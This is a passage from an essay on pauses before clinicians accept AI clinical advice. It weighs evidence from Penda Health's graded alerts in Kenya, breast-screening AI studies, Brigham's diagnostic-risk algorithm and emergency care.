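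Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, describe a version of the pause that doesn't interrupt the first readers. Two radiologists read the mammograms as usual, then an AI read them too and sent some cases for further review. This could find 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women than double reading alone. The design suits screening because women can usually wait a few days for the result, while patients in an emergency department often can't.

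### Graded alerts at Penda Health in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, and who often have no senior colleague to ask. Its AI Consult tool uses an LLM to check their notes during the visit. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain how it grades its responses:

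- **Green:** A tick appears, and the clinician carries on.
- **Yellow:** A bell appears, and the clinician can choose whether to open the advice.
- **Red:** A pop-up appears, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but can leave the plan unchanged.

The tool checks each part of the record when the clinician moves on from it, so it responds to a judgment the clinician has already written down. Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The first design also had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Early versions showed too many red alerts about missing details in the patient's history, so Penda raised the threshold.

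The colours identified riskier diagnoses but not riskier choices of tests. Independent physicians judged the diagnosis to be wrong or inadequate in 46% of visits that ended with a red response for diagnosis, 35% of those that ended in yellow and 21% of those that ended in green. For the choice of tests, the rates were about 30% whatever the colour. A hospital that used such a tool to trigger pauses would therefore have to test each type of alert separately. Problems also remain in cases the tool passes as safe, as the 21% rate for green responses shows. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, so all these rates are uncertain.

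In the first weeks, when Penda used red alerts alone, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red response still in place, about the same as among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then fixed technical faults, coached its staff and showed each clinician how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the comparison group. In the Pennsylvania trial, the alert's effect faded over time. Penda's experience suggests that a hospital can prevent this, but only if it keeps working on the alerts and with the clinicians who receive them.

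In that later period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Their median time with a patient was 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool prevents one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits. Preventing one therefore takes about an hour of extra time with patients, during which the tool also prevents other errors. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

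*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of an almost identical tool, with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Within 14 days, treatment had failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the AI (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is compatible with a modest benefit or none. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics.

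Michigan Public (2026) reports one case in which the tool seems to have mattered. A clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She says that without the AI's check, she would have sent the child home. Cases like this can be real but too rare to show up in a trial of this size.

The trial also showed that rejecting good advice was a much bigger problem at Penda than accepting bad advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 716.

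Suppose Penda added a pause that made clinicians question each red alert before following it, with the same effects as in the invented example. Across these 1,000 alerts, clinicians would accept bad advice about eight fewer times and reject good advice about 18 more times. Penda would do better to put the pause before clinicians dismiss a red alert. The pause need not add much time. In the trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, with a difference of at most about a minute.

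### The Brigham risk algorithm

Brigham and Women's Hospital tried to predict which patients needed a time-out, regardless of whether an AI had given advice. *Development and Piloting of a Real-Time Ehr-Based Predictive Algorithm for Diagnostic Error* (Lam, Dalal and colleagues) describes the algorithm behind the warnings on the hospital's dashboard. The algorithm scores each patient using risk factors such as confusion, a language barrier, a transfer from another hospital, several consultants, a recent emergency visit, a change of team and a growing need for oxygen. The dashboard shows the patient as green, yellow or red.

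To test the colours, the researchers asked clinicians whether they would take a time-out for randomly chosen patients. Clinicians answered yes for 7% of low-risk cases, 25% of moderate-risk cases and 54% of high-risk cases. A yellow or red flag appeared for 92% of the cases in which clinicians would take a time-out, but also for 58% of the cases in which they saw no need for one.

Holding a time-out for every yellow or red flag would not save much time, because so many of the flags are false alarms. If 200 of 1,000 patients needed a time-out, the algorithm would flag 184 of them and 464 others, so the hospital would hold a time-out for nearly two-thirds of its patients. Using only the red flags would reduce the number of time-outs but miss more of the patients who need one.

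The poll also measured only what clinicians thought, and they answered for fewer than half of the 99 patients chosen. Clinicians will say no if they don't suspect a mistake, but a flag would be most useful when there is a mistake they don't suspect. Lam and colleagues planned to compare the scores with errors that reviewers found in patients' charts. The hospital later studied the algorithm, the card and the patient questionnaire together but could not establish whether errors fell.

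For AI advice, the hospital would also need to know how often the AI errs for patients in each colour category. A patient with several consultants and a confusing history may be hard for both doctors and software, or the software may handle the complexity well. A silent trial could measure these error rates before the hospital requires any pauses.

### If the AI is better than the clinician

A more fundamental objection is that extra human checks may make the AI's answers worse on tasks where it outperforms clinicians. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), the JAMA essay mentioned earlier, notes that on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems. This contradicts a long-standing assumption in medical computing that a person and a computer together do better than either alone.

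The formula supports this objection. If the AI in the invented example were wrong in only 1% of cases, pausing on all 1,000 would stop two errors and add about 20 wrong rejections.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that, in 115,973 mammograms from the British National Health Service, Google's AI found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but raised slightly more false alarms. In PRAIM, another breast screening study, radiologists still read the examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. They called back 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, or about one for every 95 women called back, compared with about one for every seven in the AI group as a whole. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged images, the AI group's detection rate would still have been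 16.7% higher than the control group's, with 15% fewer women called back.

The calculation shows that human review can add little when the AI's confidence is high and it is usually right. A screening programme may still decide that finding those 20 cancers justifies the anxiety and extra tests for the others.

There are good replies, but none justifies a pause on every case. Tests of medical reasoning usually give the AI a complete written case, but on a ward somebody has to notice a swollen calf and record it. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* also concedes that such tests don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice, and that many participants had never used advanced AI. They might do better with experience.

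A low average error rate can also hide groups of patients or periods for which the AI does badly. When researchers in the British study ran the AI on live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, its results had shifted enough that they had to reset its threshold. Clinicians pausing over each woman's case would probably not notice such a shift. A hospital that finds one by monitoring the AI's results can require a pause for the affected cases until the developer fixes the problem.

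The strongest reply is that clinicians use some pauses to gather facts that the AI did not have. A clinician who only thinks harder about the same information may well talk herself out of a good answer. But if she examines the patient again and learns something new, she can reject wrong advice without becoming more suspicious of right advice, and the second term of the formula falls almost to zero. When the AI is better than the clinician at weighing the evidence, she should therefore use a pause to collect more evidence and give the new findings to the AI too.

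This reasoning fits Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's suggestion that clinicians defer, scrutinise or collaborate according to how well the AI performs. It also means a hospital should be willing to drop a pause. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better than the GPT-4o model they tested, so a pause that was justified when the hospital bought a tool may do more harm than good after an update. An update can also make the tool worse at particular tasks, so there is reason to measure the error rate again instead of assuming it fell.

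### When treatment cannot wait

If a patient is getting worse by the minute, a pause can do more harm than it prevents. Suppose the AI's advice has a 30% chance of being wrong, a three-minute pause lowers overreliance by 20 percentage points, and accepting wrong advice does harm *H*. The pause then prevents an expected 0.3 × 0.2 × *H*, or 0.06*H*. If each minute of delay does 0.03*H* of harm, the pause does 0.09*H* and leaves the patient worse off, even before counting any correct advice that the pause leads clinicians to reject.

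A death in the 2025 Penda study shows why the type of advice matters too. An infant came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending that the clinician recheck the child's breathing and give oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not always appear at that stage of the rollout. Giving an infant oxygen for a few minutes does little harm if the AI is wrong, but withholding it can be fatal if the AI is right. In the formula, *L* is far larger than *H*, so no one should have to justify accepting that advice.

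The team can often start urgent treatment that it can stop later, such as oxygen or fluids, and hold the diagnostic time-out once the patient is stable, in line with the paediatric presenters' advice.

Some urgent treatments are dangerous and hard to reverse. Drugs that dissolve a clot in a stroke patient's brain work better the sooner they are given, but they can cause a fatal bleed. An open discussion of other possible diagnoses would take too long. Reading aloud a short list of reasons not to give the drug, agreed in advance by the hospital, adds almost no delay if the team does it while someone prepares the dose.

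Software that enforces a pause needs a way to bypass it in emergencies. The Pennsylvania alert had one, but for most patients the clinician had to phone the pharmacy. A safer design would let the clinician go ahead at once, record that the case was urgent, and show the question again an hour later. Some clinicians would use this bypass for cases that weren't urgent, and the hospital could check the records for them. The person at the bedside should decide whether the patient can wait, since the software may be using vital signs that are an hour old.

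There is little evidence on emergencies. The Kenyan trial excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation or referral. The German safety net was used in breast screening, where women usually have no symptoms, so its good results are weak evidence of how a similar prompt would work in a resuscitation room.
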